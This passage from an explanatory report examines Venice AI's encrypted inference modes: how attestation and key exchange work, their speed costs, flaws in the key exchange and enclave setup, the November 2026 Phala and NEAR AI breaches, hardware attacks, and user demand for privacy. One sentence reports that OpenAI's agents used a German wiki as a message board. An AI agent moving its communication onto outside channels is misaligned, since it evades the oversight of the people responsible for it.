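1. Her device creates two matching keys for the session. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
2. It picks a random number and asks Venice for the enclave's attestation. The reply also contains the enclave's public key.
3. It checks the attestation and the random number, and confirms that the public key belongs to the enclave.
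4. It uses the enclave's public key to calculate a secret that the enclave can also calculate, and turns the secret into an encryption key.
5. It encrypts the letter with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also reveals whether anyone has altered the message.
6. Venice receives the encrypted letter and relays it to NEAR AI or Phala.
7. The enclave decrypts the letter, runs the model and encrypts the answer in small pieces, using her device's public key from the first step.
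8. Venice relays the pieces, and her device decrypts them as they arrive.

Without the public key check in the third step, someone along the route could send her device their own key, read the letter, encrypt it again with the enclave's key and pass it on without either end noticing. To make the check possible, the enclave puts a value tied to its public key into the certificate before the hardware signs it. If anyone swaps the key, it no longer matches that value.

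Her own public key has no such protection. It travels to the enclave unencrypted, and Miller reports that a researcher found a way to exploit this.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

The fourth step uses elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, a method that lets two machines calculate the same secret even if someone reads everything they send each other. Venice uses a curve called secp256k1, which also secures bitcoin. Its equation is:

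y² = x³ + 7

All calculations use remainders after division by a very large prime number. If we replace that prime with 17, we can do the calculations by hand. The point (15, 13) is on this small curve because 13² = 169 and 15³ + 7 = 3,382 both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 17.

Mathematicians have a rule for "adding" two points on such a curve to get a third. On an ordinary graph, it means drawing a line through the two points, finding where the line meets the curve again, and reflecting that point across the horizontal axis. The same formulas work with remainders. Adding copies of (15, 13) gives these points:

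| Copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | (15, 13) | (2, 10) | (8, 3) | (12, 1) |

The woman's device picks 4 as its private key, so its public key is (12, 1). The enclave picks 3, so its public key is (8, 3). They exchange public keys, and each adds up copies of the point it received:

- The device adds four copies of (8, 3) and gets (5, 9).
- The enclave adds three copies of (12, 1) and gets (5, 9).

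Both results are 12 copies of the starting point, so the two machines now share a secret that neither has sent. Someone who saw both public keys could not get the secret by adding them, because that gives seven copies, (10, 15). They would have to work out one of the private keys. On this small curve they could try every possibility in minutes, but the real curve has about 10^77 points, and no known method on an ordinary computer is fast enough to find a private key.

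Venice's sample program takes the first coordinate of the shared point, 5 in this example, and runs it through a fingerprint function to produce the encryption key. The program makes a new key pair for each message it encrypts, so working out one message's key does not reveal the others.

### What Venice still sees

Venice's E2EE mode hides the text of a message but not the fact that the user sent it. Venice still handles the same metadata as in its other modes. It can also calculate the message's length by subtracting the 93 bytes that encryption adds to every message.

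Developers who copy the sample program could reveal much more in a long conversation. The program encrypts the user's messages and the system prompt, but not the model's messages. Chat apps resend the conversation with each new message, so an app built this way would send the model's earlier answers to Venice as readable text. An answer to the woman's letter would probably repeat most of its contents. Venice's own app may handle this differently.

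### What users give up

Some of Venice's features do not work in E2EE mode because they require access to the conversation outside the enclave. The model cannot search the web, because the search terms would reveal what the user is asking about. Venice also turns off memory and summaries. The mode does not accept uploaded files, so the woman has to paste the text of her letter.

TEE mode is less restrictive because Venice can read the prompt. In August 2026, Venice made chat memory available on TEE models, but only with end-to-end encryption off, according to Venice's *Changelog* (2026). A customer who wants the model to remember earlier chats must therefore let Venice's software read them.

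Venice's servers also cannot add their usual instructions to an encrypted prompt. Venice has used those instructions to make models' answers less restrained, so the same model could give more cautious answers in E2EE mode unless the app adds similar instructions before encrypting.

Tool use is less reliable too. Developers often give a model a list of functions it can ask their software to run, such as checking a calendar. Only some E2EE models support this, and Venice does not encrypt the list. If a law firm's app offered a function called "search_dismissal_cases", Venice could read its name and description but not the prompt.

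The independent program on docs.rs avoids this by putting the list inside the encrypted prompt and instructing the model to write its requests in a fixed format. If the model makes a formatting mistake, the program can prompt it again. But if the answer is already streaming to the user, the program has to abandon that answer.

Customers also lose access to closed models in these modes. In November 2026, Venice's *Models* catalogue page listed GPT, Claude and Gemini only in Anonymous mode. Venice cannot run these models in an enclave because it does not have their parameters. Their makers would have to do it, and Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.

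The choice of open-weight models is also narrower, and it changes quickly. By the end of August, Venice had retired at least four of the 11 models it launched with in March. But E2EE users could still use large, current models, which by November included Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's flagship.

### How much slower enclaves are

Once the data is on the GPU, the model runs at normal speed. The delay comes mainly from moving data and instructions between the main processor and the GPU, which happens repeatedly while the model writes an answer.

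Studies have measured very different slowdowns. In the table, "batch" means the number of requests that the GPU handles at once.

| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 3 billion parameters, batches of 4 to 16 | 28.5% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 8 billion parameters, batches of 4 to 16 | 4.6% slower |
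| Biderman and colleagues | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | 32 billion parameters, average for batches of 1 to 128 | 0.3% fewer requests per second |
| H100 study of July 2026 | H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, many users at once | 11.5% to 20.2% lower throughput |

The July figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Throughput is the total work the GPU completes in a given time.

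Large models slow down by a smaller percentage in Biderman and colleagues' tests because each transfer adds a roughly fixed delay. If transfers add one millisecond to each step of writing an answer, a small model that needs four milliseconds per step becomes 25% slower, while a large model that needs 40 becomes only 2.5% slower.

This may also explain why the July study found a larger penalty for a model of almost the same size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it finishes each step quickly, like a small model. Many open-weight models that Venice offers work this way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, has 552 billion parameters but uses 16 billion to write each token. The 0.3% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for much of Venice's catalogue. Models that need several GPUs also send data between them, which single-GPU tests do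 not measure.

Results for busy servers also conflict. Biderman and colleagues found that the penalty grew significantly at batches of 32 or more. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested Nvidia's H200 with Intel TDX, reports that the penalty shrank as batches and prompts grew. The two teams used different processors and software, so neither result is enough to predict how a busy host would perform.

Better software can reduce the problem, but newer hardware has not removed it. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that the relative slowdown from these transfers is larger on Blackwell GPUs than on Hopper. In confidential mode, transfers that would normally overlap have to run one at a time. Faster encryption would not change this, and some techniques that speed up ordinary servers have to be removed or redesigned. The researchers recovered some of the lost speed by making such changes in software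 that runs real services.

NEAR AI reported about 5% to 10% more delay when it announced its cloud service. At 10%, an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take 22. Users may notice the delay at the start of a chat more, because checking the processor and GPU took two to six seconds in Biderman and colleagues' prototype.

The host notices lost throughput more than its customers do. If a GPU produces 20% fewer answers in an hour, each answer costs 25% more to produce. Venice's surcharge on Kimi K3.1 Pro is also 25%, but this may be a coincidence, since Venice has not explained the price and charges nothing extra for encryption on GLM 5.3.

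### Why not keep the prompt encrypted throughout?

An enclave has to decrypt the prompt before the model can use it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer do calculations on data it cannot read. As a toy example, suppose a user encrypts the numbers 2 and 3 by multiplying them by a secret number, 7. A server that doesn't know the secret adds the results, 14 and 21, to get 35, and the user divides by 7 to get the answer, 5.

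Anyone could soon break that code. Secure versions hide each number in a much larger object and add random noise, which grows with every calculation. The server has to keep reducing the noise before it drowns out the answer, which takes a lot of computing. Language models make this worse because they do billions of multiplications for each token. They also use operations that homomorphic encryption can only approximate.

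Biderman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the existing alternatives to enclaves either made answers worse or ran "several orders of magnitude slower". At three orders of magnitude, or 1,000 times slower, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost three hours. At four, it would take more than a day. The woman would no longer have to trust Intel, Nvidia or the code in the enclave to keep her letter secret, but the delay would probably make these methods impractical for her.

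## Flaws and breaches found in the encrypted modes

Attestation protects people only if somebody checks the certificates and understands what they leave out. In August 2026 Juraj Bednar, a Slovak developer, did this for Venice's E2EE mode. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, he confirmed much of what Venice says about the mode, but he also found ways in which Phala, one of the two firms that run the enclaves, might still be able to read prompts. Other researchers found another flaw that autumn, and attackers broke into both firms.

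### Where the encryption ends

Bednar did the audit while improving a program he had written to encrypt prompts for E2EE mode. He verified Intel's signature on the enclave's certificate, but on Phala's route that enclave is a gateway and does not run the model. The gateway decrypts the prompt and passes it to a router, which passes it to a GPU machine. The encryption from the user's device therefore ends at the gateway, and the device checks only the gateway's certificate.

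The gateway then checks the router on the user's behalf. It asks the router for a certificate, verifies it, and ties the connection to the key in that certificate, so it cannot check one machine and send the prompt to another. It also signs a receipt identifying the router's certificate, which Bednar downloaded and verified himself. If the woman with the dismissal letter trusts the gateway's code, she can trust its check of the router too, but she now depends on several machines and can examine only one of them directly.

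### The gaps Bednar found

Bednar ranked the gaps in a summary on the social network Nostr, where he posts as Juraj (2026). He considered two of them the most serious for confidentiality.

The gateway's startup script can install a key that lets someone log in remotely with full control of the machine. An encrypted setting determines whether it does, and the certificate looks the same either way. Bednar could not tell whether Phala had installed such a key. If it had, whoever held the key could read every prompt in the gateway, and customers' checks would still succeed.

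He was also concerned about the software on the GPU machine, because no fingerprint covers it. That software could save a copy of the letter without changing any certificate.

The other gaps make the certificates weaker evidence, but most of them would not expose a prompt on their own.

| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The gateway forwards a prompt even if the next machine fails its check | The receipt records the failure, but the prompt has already gone |
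| The gateway builds its program from source code at startup, using stored files that have no fingerprint | The certificate identifies the recipe, not the finished program, so an altered file could change what runs |
| The gateway uses an unpublished development version of its operating system | It has login features that a finished product should leave out, and outsiders cannot rebuild it to see what starts |
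| The settings allow public logs and detailed error messages | Pieces of failed requests could end up in the logs |
| The gateway does not publish the random number it sends to the router | Outsiders cannot rule out that the router's certificate is an old one |
| The certificates do not cover the model's parameters | The host could substitute a cheaper or altered model |

Phala's gateway already had a setting that stops it from forwarding a prompt after a failed check. The setting was off for Venice's traffic, and Venice's API rejected requests to turn it on.

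Bednar did not count the missing check on the model's parameters as a privacy problem, since a substituted model gives worse answers but does not leak the question. That is true of an ordinary chat, but in an app where the model can call tools, an altered model could perhaps put private text into a request to another service.

Despite these gaps, Bednar thought E2EE might be the best choice for many people, because it offers "more evidence than a promise from an API provider". A host in Private mode can change its software at any time without customers noticing, while Phala would have to exploit one of the gaps to do so. Bednar thought ruling out the login key and refusing to forward prompts after failed checks would make the system "genuinely hard to break".

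He also concluded that Venice itself could not read E2EE prompts. Three months later, another researcher found a flaw that undermined this.

### The key that encrypts the answer

The request includes the user's public key in a header, a line of readable information. The enclave needs this key to encrypt the answer. The source code of *venice-e2ee-proxy*, the independent program on docs.rs, also defines a header for the key.

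According to Andrew Miller, Venice's server rewrites the header containing the key on every request, and the enclave cannot tell whether that key belongs to the user. A dishonest Venice employee, or someone who broke into its servers, could substitute another key and read the answer. A security researcher known as KTibow reported in November 2026 that the flaw breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption, and wrote on X that Venice or Phala could use it to extract the whole conversation.

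The user's device encrypts her message, but it sends the key for encrypting the reply outside that encryption, where someone could change it. The device checks that it has the enclave's real key, but the enclave never checks that it has the device's. Two standard ways to prevent this are to put the device's key inside the encrypted message or to tie the key to the message so that the enclave would detect any change. Venice's app and the enclave software would both have to support the new format, and the enclaves would have to reject the old one.

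NEAR AI designed the format that Venice uses, and Phala kept it as a "legacy" option. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw. Bednar's summary focuses on what runs inside the enclaves, which may be why he overlooked a problem in the messages between them and the user.

In E2EE mode, a thief who only copies traffic from Venice's servers still gets scrambled text, whereas in TEE mode they could read it. Exploiting KTibow's flaw requires changing requests as they pass through, which Miller describes as something an insider or intruder could do, not something anyone has done. But E2EE is meant to protect users from someone in full control of Venice's servers, and such a person could exploit the flaw.

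Venice tells developers in its guide that "only the TEE can decrypt" their prompts. This may be accurate for the prompt as it leaves the device, but it does not cover the answer, which may quote most of the prompt. By early December, Venice did not appear to have replied publicly to KTibow or announced a fix.

### A Phala server in bypass mode

Phala sells only inference that runs in enclaves, so its business depends on the hardware keeping intruders out. In November 2026 it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after Dragos's test with bait prompts. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, writes that the breached server was running in a "developer bypass mode".

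Programmers use such modes to test software without satisfying every security check. A server left in that mode can answer customers normally, so its answers don't reveal that a protection is missing. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller thinks an enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

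Phala had some warning, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which customers' requests passed through software in bypass mode. Bednar's August findings are also relevant, because if the breached server was behind the gateway, a gateway that forwards prompts after a failed check might not have kept prompts from reaching that server.

This was Phala's second serious breach in six months. An attacker had used a bug in the API of Phala Cloud, its service for renting enclaves, to change other customers' enclaves. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker added a script that ran before the customers' own programs and may have read their decrypted settings, which can include passwords. The company told affected customers to replace their enclaves and any secrets stored in those settings. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) dates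 the attack to 31 May and 1 June and reports that the company reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved.

Phala also lost business because of the November breach. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion model tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent nothing after 11 November. Miller points out that enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three providers it removed. This is weak evidence that enclave-based providers are less secure than others, because Phala is only one company.

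### How an attacker got into NEAR AI

NEAR AI had its enclaves switched on, but an attacker got into one by exploiting the software inside it. The company runs models with SGLang, a widely used open-source program. Administrators send commands to SGLang through addresses called control routes. The route for updating a model's parameters can run the data it receives as code, so administrators should protect it with a password.

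Miller found that NEAR AI's published configuration files never set a password. The company relied on its own proxy to block outside requests to the control routes, but a bug in the proxy let one through, and the attacker used it to run their own code inside the enclave. A password or a working proxy would probably have stopped the attack. Attestation and memory encryption could not have stopped it, because the flaw was in the software inside the enclave.

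NEAR AI said the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, so the attacker may have had access for longer than the one day when NEAR AI says requests were exposed.

The attacker also moved from the server into other systems and took:

- account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired
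- chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that did not run in an enclave
- two customers' API keys, which had appeared in logs

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations. It cancelled the stolen keys, replaced its other passwords and keys, and fixed the SGLang flaw on all its servers.

The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had come close to preventing the attack. It had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software since July. It noted in August that the control routes needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But it missed the bug in the proxy and did not realise that one of the routes could run code.

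### Did Venice users' prompts leak?

NEAR AI and Phala both run models for Venice, so their breaches may have exposed Venice users' prompts, but no public evidence shows that they did. NEAR AI did not mention Venice in its incident report, and it is unclear whether the breached Phala server handled any of Venice's requests.

If the woman's letter passed through the affected NEAR AI server on 8 November, the attacker could have read it even if she used E2EE mode. The attacker would not have seen her Venice account but would have seen the name at the bottom of the letter.

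A Venice customer whose request passed through the hacked server might never find out. NEAR AI wrote to people whose account details or agents the attacker had accessed, and said that users who had not heard from it did not need to do anything. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), the company did not say whether it had contacted people whose requests passed through the server. NEAR AI probably cannot contact Venice's customers, since Venice sends it their requests without their names. Venice would have to warn them, and if it does not know which requests reached that server, it could only warn everyone who used a NEAR AI model at the time.

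The web browser Brave had the same problem. In October it announced that its assistant, Leo, was running some chats in NEAR AI's enclaves. NEAR AI has not said whether the attacker could have seen any of those chats.

### What a professional audit found at WhatsApp

Meta faced similar risks when it built an enclave system to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. It let the security firm Trail of Bits audit the system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which the firm published in April 2026, reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, all of them minor.

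Several of these flaws resemble the gaps at Phala. WhatsApp's enclave loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the enclave's fingerprint. An insider could have used one of those settings to load a malicious program into the enclave, and the certificate would still have looked valid. Phala's stored build files and possible login key can also change what happens in the enclave without changing the certificate.

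The auditors also found that the host could supply false information about the machine's hardware. The enclave would then give a fake device access to its memory, and the host could use that access to read messages. Meta added a startup check of this information.

WhatsApp's certificates also did not expire or include a random number from the user's phone, so someone who broke into an enclave once could keep its certificate and keys and impersonate it indefinitely. Meta now ties each certificate to a single connection. Venice's design already includes a random number from the user's device, but Bednar could not confirm that the router's certificate was equally fresh.

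Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect private AI if developers get hundreds of details right. It blamed the problems on mistakes in building and running the system, not on the basic idea, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

Careful programming cannot protect an enclave if someone can open the server and tamper with its memory. Since 2025, researchers have shown that they can do this cheaply by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module.

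| Attack | Published | Equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Less than 45 minutes with the machine | Steals a key that signs certificates for SGX, an older Intel enclave |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | About $1,000 | About 15 minutes with the machine | Forges certificates for Intel TDX |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Control of the server's software, plus brief physical access | Breaks memory protection on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |

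The details of WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. The details of DDRop come from The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

DDRop works because these processors check that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. Suppose the processor replaces a 3 in memory with a 5. The interposer discards the change, so the processor later reads the old 3, which still decrypts correctly. By discarding selected changes, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory, although they showed this only in TDX's default mode. They also changed the recorded fingerprint, so a machine they controlled could pass as a trusted one.

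A forged certificate is especially dangerous because it can come from outside the host's data centre. An Intel certificate identifies a genuine processor but not its location. An attacker could extract a signing key from a server they own and use it to vouch for a fake enclave. They would still have to direct a Venice user's requests to that enclave, for example by controlling Venice's servers.

An attacker needs physical access to the particular machine running an enclave to attack it while it is handling prompts. Guards and cameras make this difficult for an outsider in a well-run data centre, but the machine's owner can walk in, and enclaves are supposed to protect prompts from the owner too. The machines in Phala's network have many owners, so trusting Phala's own staff may not be enough.

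Intel and AMD do not treat these physical attacks as flaws they must fix. According to the essay, neither company can solve the problem with an update, so it will last as long as the hardware. Intel has published a standard that lets a host sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would help users reject a certificate from a stranger's machine, but not one from a dishonest host.

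Users also have to trust the chip makers not to sign false certificates. Bednar doubts that Intel would risk its reputation to help a company as small as Phala or Venice. The Ritual employee worries more about secret government orders, since Intel and AMD probably keep the master keys for their processors, though the essay describes this as speculative. A government would also need access to the traffic.

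### Which failures are preventable?

Better practice could prevent most of the failures found so far, but it cannot make the existing hardware safe from physical attack.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop | New chips. Until then, tight control over who can touch the servers |
| Unmeasured code | Phala's GPU software and build files, WhatsApp's late settings | Including everything in the fingerprint, or rejecting whatever is outside it |
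| Configuration | Phala's bypass mode, NEAR AI's missing password, forwarding after failed checks | Automatic tests that block an unsafe server from going live |
| Protocol design | Venice's unprotected answer key, WhatsApp's reusable certificates | A new message format, reviewed before launch |
| Bugs in measured code | NEAR AI's proxy | Less code in the enclave, more testing and quick repairs |

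Configuration should come first because it is usually easy to correct and contributed to both November breaches, neither of which required physical access to a machine. NEAR AI could have set a password, and Phala could have refused to send customers' requests to a server in bypass mode.

Unmeasured code takes more work to address, because hosts have to publish software that outsiders can rebuild exactly, which even Meta has found difficult. Bugs will never disappear completely, because a program that runs large language models is complicated and changes often, but a smaller program in the enclave would leave fewer places for them.

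Publishing the code and settings helps attackers as well as reviewers. Anyone who opened the right file could see that NEAR AI's password was missing. It is therefore important that friendly reviewers look first, but Miller writes that few people are paid to do so. In 2025 the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, the open-source system on which NEAR AI and Phala built their services. Miller says the software has had no other professional audits. He also knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers its private inference.

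Volunteers such as Bednar and Miller do most of the checking. Miller runs a dashboard that tests about 20 providers every day. The volunteers' work has exposed problems, but four of their reviews missed the flaw in Venice's encryption. Professionals might have missed it too, but they could spend weeks on the whole system and send it false messages to see what it accepts, as Trail of Bits recommends.

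Venice could easily afford an audit from the $65 million it raised. It would need more than one, because an audit covers only the version the auditors examined, and teemoon counted dozens of new versions of NEAR AI's software in a few months. A bug bounty would give researchers a reason to keep looking for flaws between audits.

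## Demand for private AI and the competing services

Venice's backers are betting that people will keep telling chatbots about their health, legal trouble and relationships, and that some will pay for privacy. Forster and Koh, whose firm was not among the eight investors SiliconANGLE named, described it as a bet on AI that is "powerful and private at the same time". Investors in the round used more political language. Brian Armstrong of Coinbase praised Venice as infrastructure for freedom, and Archetype titled its announcement *Self-Sovereign Intelligence*.

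Even if privacy is worth defending, the investment in Venice will pay off only if enough people see a risk in ordinary chatbots and choose Venice over free or cheaper ways of reducing that risk.

### Chats in court

In November 2025, after an order earlier that year to keep deleted conversations, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to give the Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the November order in January 2026. Few of the people who wrote those conversations are likely to have had any connection to the case. Removing names protects them only partly, as with Venice's Anonymous mode.

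Investigators can also use a known prompt to find the person who wrote it. In October 2025 Forbes reported on a US warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify a suspect who had told an undercover agent about their prompts. OpenAI could search its stored conversations for the text, but Venice would have no conversations to search if it keeps its promise not to store them.

US law protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients (attorney–client privilege) and material prepared for a lawsuit (work product). In February 2026 two federal courts reached different results on chatbots, and neither ruling binds other courts. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York let prosecutors use documents that a fraud defendant had written with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed, and the defendant's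 lawyers had not told him to use Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material, because she had used the chatbot as a tool to prepare her case.

Venice would not have helped Heppner much. Users have a better argument that their prompts were confidential if the service cannot read them, but the service still isn't a lawyer. The FBI found Heppner's documents in a search of his home, and a similar search could find Venice conversations, which are saved on the user's own device. In a civil case, the other side can usually demand relevant files from that device.

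Users have also sued OpenAI over privacy. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss one such case, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The next month two other users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. That allegation is unproven, but OpenAI's defence in the earlier case arguably supports Venice's pitch for private AI, because it depends on users having agreed that others may see their prompts.

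### What people say and what they pay for

Surveys find that many people are concerned about privacy but don't always act accordingly. In Cisco's 2024 Consumer Privacy Survey of about 2,600 adults in 12 countries, 84% of generative AI users were concerned about their data becoming public, but 30% had entered personal or confidential information, such as financial or health details.

Even privacy and security professionals enter sensitive information into AI tools. In Cisco's 2025 survey of about 2,600 of them, 64% worried about sharing it accidentally this way, while nearly half admitted entering employees' personal data or non-public company information. In a 2023 Pew survey of 5,101 US adults, which was not limited to AI, 56% said they often agreed to privacy policies without reading them. Both surveys predate most of Venice's growth, and Cisco sells security products.

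Payments are better evidence of demand than polls, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without spending anything. Forster and Koh used the VVV burned for each new subscription to estimate that Venice was gaining 1,596 subscribers a day in August 2026, and that these subscribers paid an average of $23.06 a month. At that average, Venice's $70 million run-rate revenue would come from about 253,000 subscribers, or fewer once API sales are excluded.

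OpenAI expected 122 million people to be paying for ChatGPT in 2026, according to a headline listed alongside The Information's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*. That is more than 480 times Venice's 253,000. Most people who pay for a chatbot have so far chosen one that can store what they write. A small share can still be a good business, since adding 1% of OpenAI's expected subscribers would make Venice almost six times as large.

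At August's pace, Venice would sign up 253,000 people in a little over five months, so either most of its growth was very recent or many subscribers were leaving. The number who stay for a second year will be a better measure of demand than the number who sign up after a frightening news story.

Venice's customers may not be paying extra for privacy. Its Pro plan costs $18 a month, while ChatGPT's long-standing Plus plan costs $20 and its cheaper plan costs $8. Someone who chooses Venice over Plus gets its privacy for $2 less a month. Only customers who would otherwise have chosen the $8 plan or paid nothing are clearly paying more for something Venice offers.

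### OpenAI and the mathematicians' drafts

A dispute in September 2026 illustrated the risk of sharing ideas with an AI company. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids that carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

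Buckmaster asked OpenAI employees whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. They told him it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

Some coverage reported his question as an accusation. Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that the two mathematicians accused OpenAI of combing through their logs to steal their work. Buckmaster said in his statement, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

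OpenAI said it had started on 1 September after hearing a rumour, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was published. According to its post, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company had offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. But it conceded a small chance that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

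The next day OpenAI gave The New York Times a firmer answer, saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. The denial did not mention Alpöge's prompts or anything older than two months.

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had asked OpenAI similar questions about an earlier proof, after he and a colleague spent months discussing a related problem in ChatGPT. According to Notebookcheck, he received a one-line reply that this had not happened. Thom now argues that the reply covered only direct access to his chats and did not address whether they were used for training.

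No public evidence shows that OpenAI used anyone's drafts to find the proof. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that all the labs read chats and copy ideas "every day", but a company like his could gain from distrust of the labs. The episode shows how hard it is for users to find out what happened to their data, since they had to ask OpenAI and could not check its answer.

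Venice's Anonymous mode would have changed little for Buckmaster and Alpöge. If they had used GPT through Venice, OpenAI would still have received their drafts, and very few people could have written them. To keep the drafts from OpenAI, they would have had to use an open-weight model on machines that OpenAI didn't run.

They also had simpler ways to keep their data out of training. By default OpenAI does not train on data from enterprise customers, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Both options, like part of Anonymous mode, depend on OpenAI keeping its word.

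### What moved VVV

VVV rose sharply around the time of the dispute, from roughly $14 in mid-August to a record $34.53 on 21 September. The August price is an estimate based on the total value of $1.1 billion that Forster and Koh reported. DIEM reached its record on 9 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

The timing suggests that the dispute helped, but OpenAI had other bad news that week. Forlini also described a report that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and criticism of changes to the company's benchmark results. Traders may have been reacting to all of this or just to a rising price.

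VVV had also jumped on news that had less to do with how AI companies treat prompts.

| News | Change in VVV | What the news was about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, an AI agent platform, recommends Venice (early 2026) | Up 35% in a day | A new source of customers |
| US bars foreigners from Anthropic's Fable model (June 2026) | Up 40% from the week's low, to $17.70 | Access to models |
| Mathematicians' dispute with OpenAI (September 2026) | From about $14 in mid-August to $34.53 | Use of customers' data |

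The OpenClaw figure is from yyctrader's *Venice AI Surges Above $600 Million Valuation*, and the June figure is from BanklessTimes' *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026). By the day before the funding announcement, VVV had fallen back to about $12.37, slightly below the low from which it jumped in June. The ban was also mixed news for Venice, which could itself lose access to Anthropic's models.

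New customers don't need to buy either crypto token to use Venice, so the price of VVV mostly reflects what traders expect and can change a lot even if Venice gains no customers.

Venice's traffic through OpenRouter rose 38% between October and mid-November, according to daily totals in EconoTimes, while the price of VVV had fallen to about $21 by early November, nearly 40% below its September record. The traffic data start too late to show whether Venice gained customers in September, and developers on OpenRouter may not have had the dispute in mind.

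New subscriptions would be a better test. Venice burns some VVV for each one, and the burns are public. Forster and Koh's breakdown of the burns implies roughly 1,350 new subscribers a day in July, against 1,596 in their August count, so sign-ups were already growing before the dispute. The dispute brought Venice real customers if the daily number rose well above that trend after 8 September and those subscribers stayed, but it brought speculators if only the price of VVV jumped.

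### Privacy, price or choice of models?

Delphi Digital lists three things that set Venice apart: privacy, the lack of built-in content filters, and access to many models in one place. A subscriber may want all three, and Venice's revenue figures don't show how much revenue each one brings in.

Forster and Koh found in August that Venice charged about 20% more than the models' makers, for closed and open-weight models alike. Some customers evidently valued anonymity, payment in crypto or a single account enough to pay the difference. By December Venice had cut its price for Claude Opus 4.7 by a sixth, to match Anthropic's. If use of the model then rose sharply, many of its customers cared more about price than privacy.

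The API is also a large part of the business. Forster and Koh attributed 19% of VVV burns to Venice's policy of spending 5% of API purchases on the token. If that share applies to July, customers bought about $1.7 million of API credit under the policy, equal to 29% of a month's revenue at the rate Venice reported. The policy began only on 17 July, so total API purchases for the month were probably higher. A developer whose program sorts product reviews has little reason to hide them, and may have chosen Venice for a model that is cheap or hard to find elsewhere.

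Forster and Koh write that video makes up a tiny fraction of API requests but brings in an outsized share of credit revenue. They think Venice's privacy could make video a growth opportunity. But Venice offers its encrypted modes only for text, so video customers have to rely on the company's promises of privacy, and some may care more about its lighter restrictions than about privacy.

Venice could settle much of this by publishing how customers divide their requests among the four privacy modes. Data on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be especially informative, because customers who pay extra for encryption on that model, and give up web search and file uploads, must care about privacy. Encryption is free on GLM 5.3, so comparing the two models would show how many people want it only when it costs nothing.

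Use of the E2EE models after the November breaches is another test of whether customers care mainly about encryption. If they do, many should have left when they learned that attackers had broken into both firms that run the models. If use barely changed, customers either trusted the repairs, had not heard about the breaches, or used the models for another reason.

### What rival services let users check

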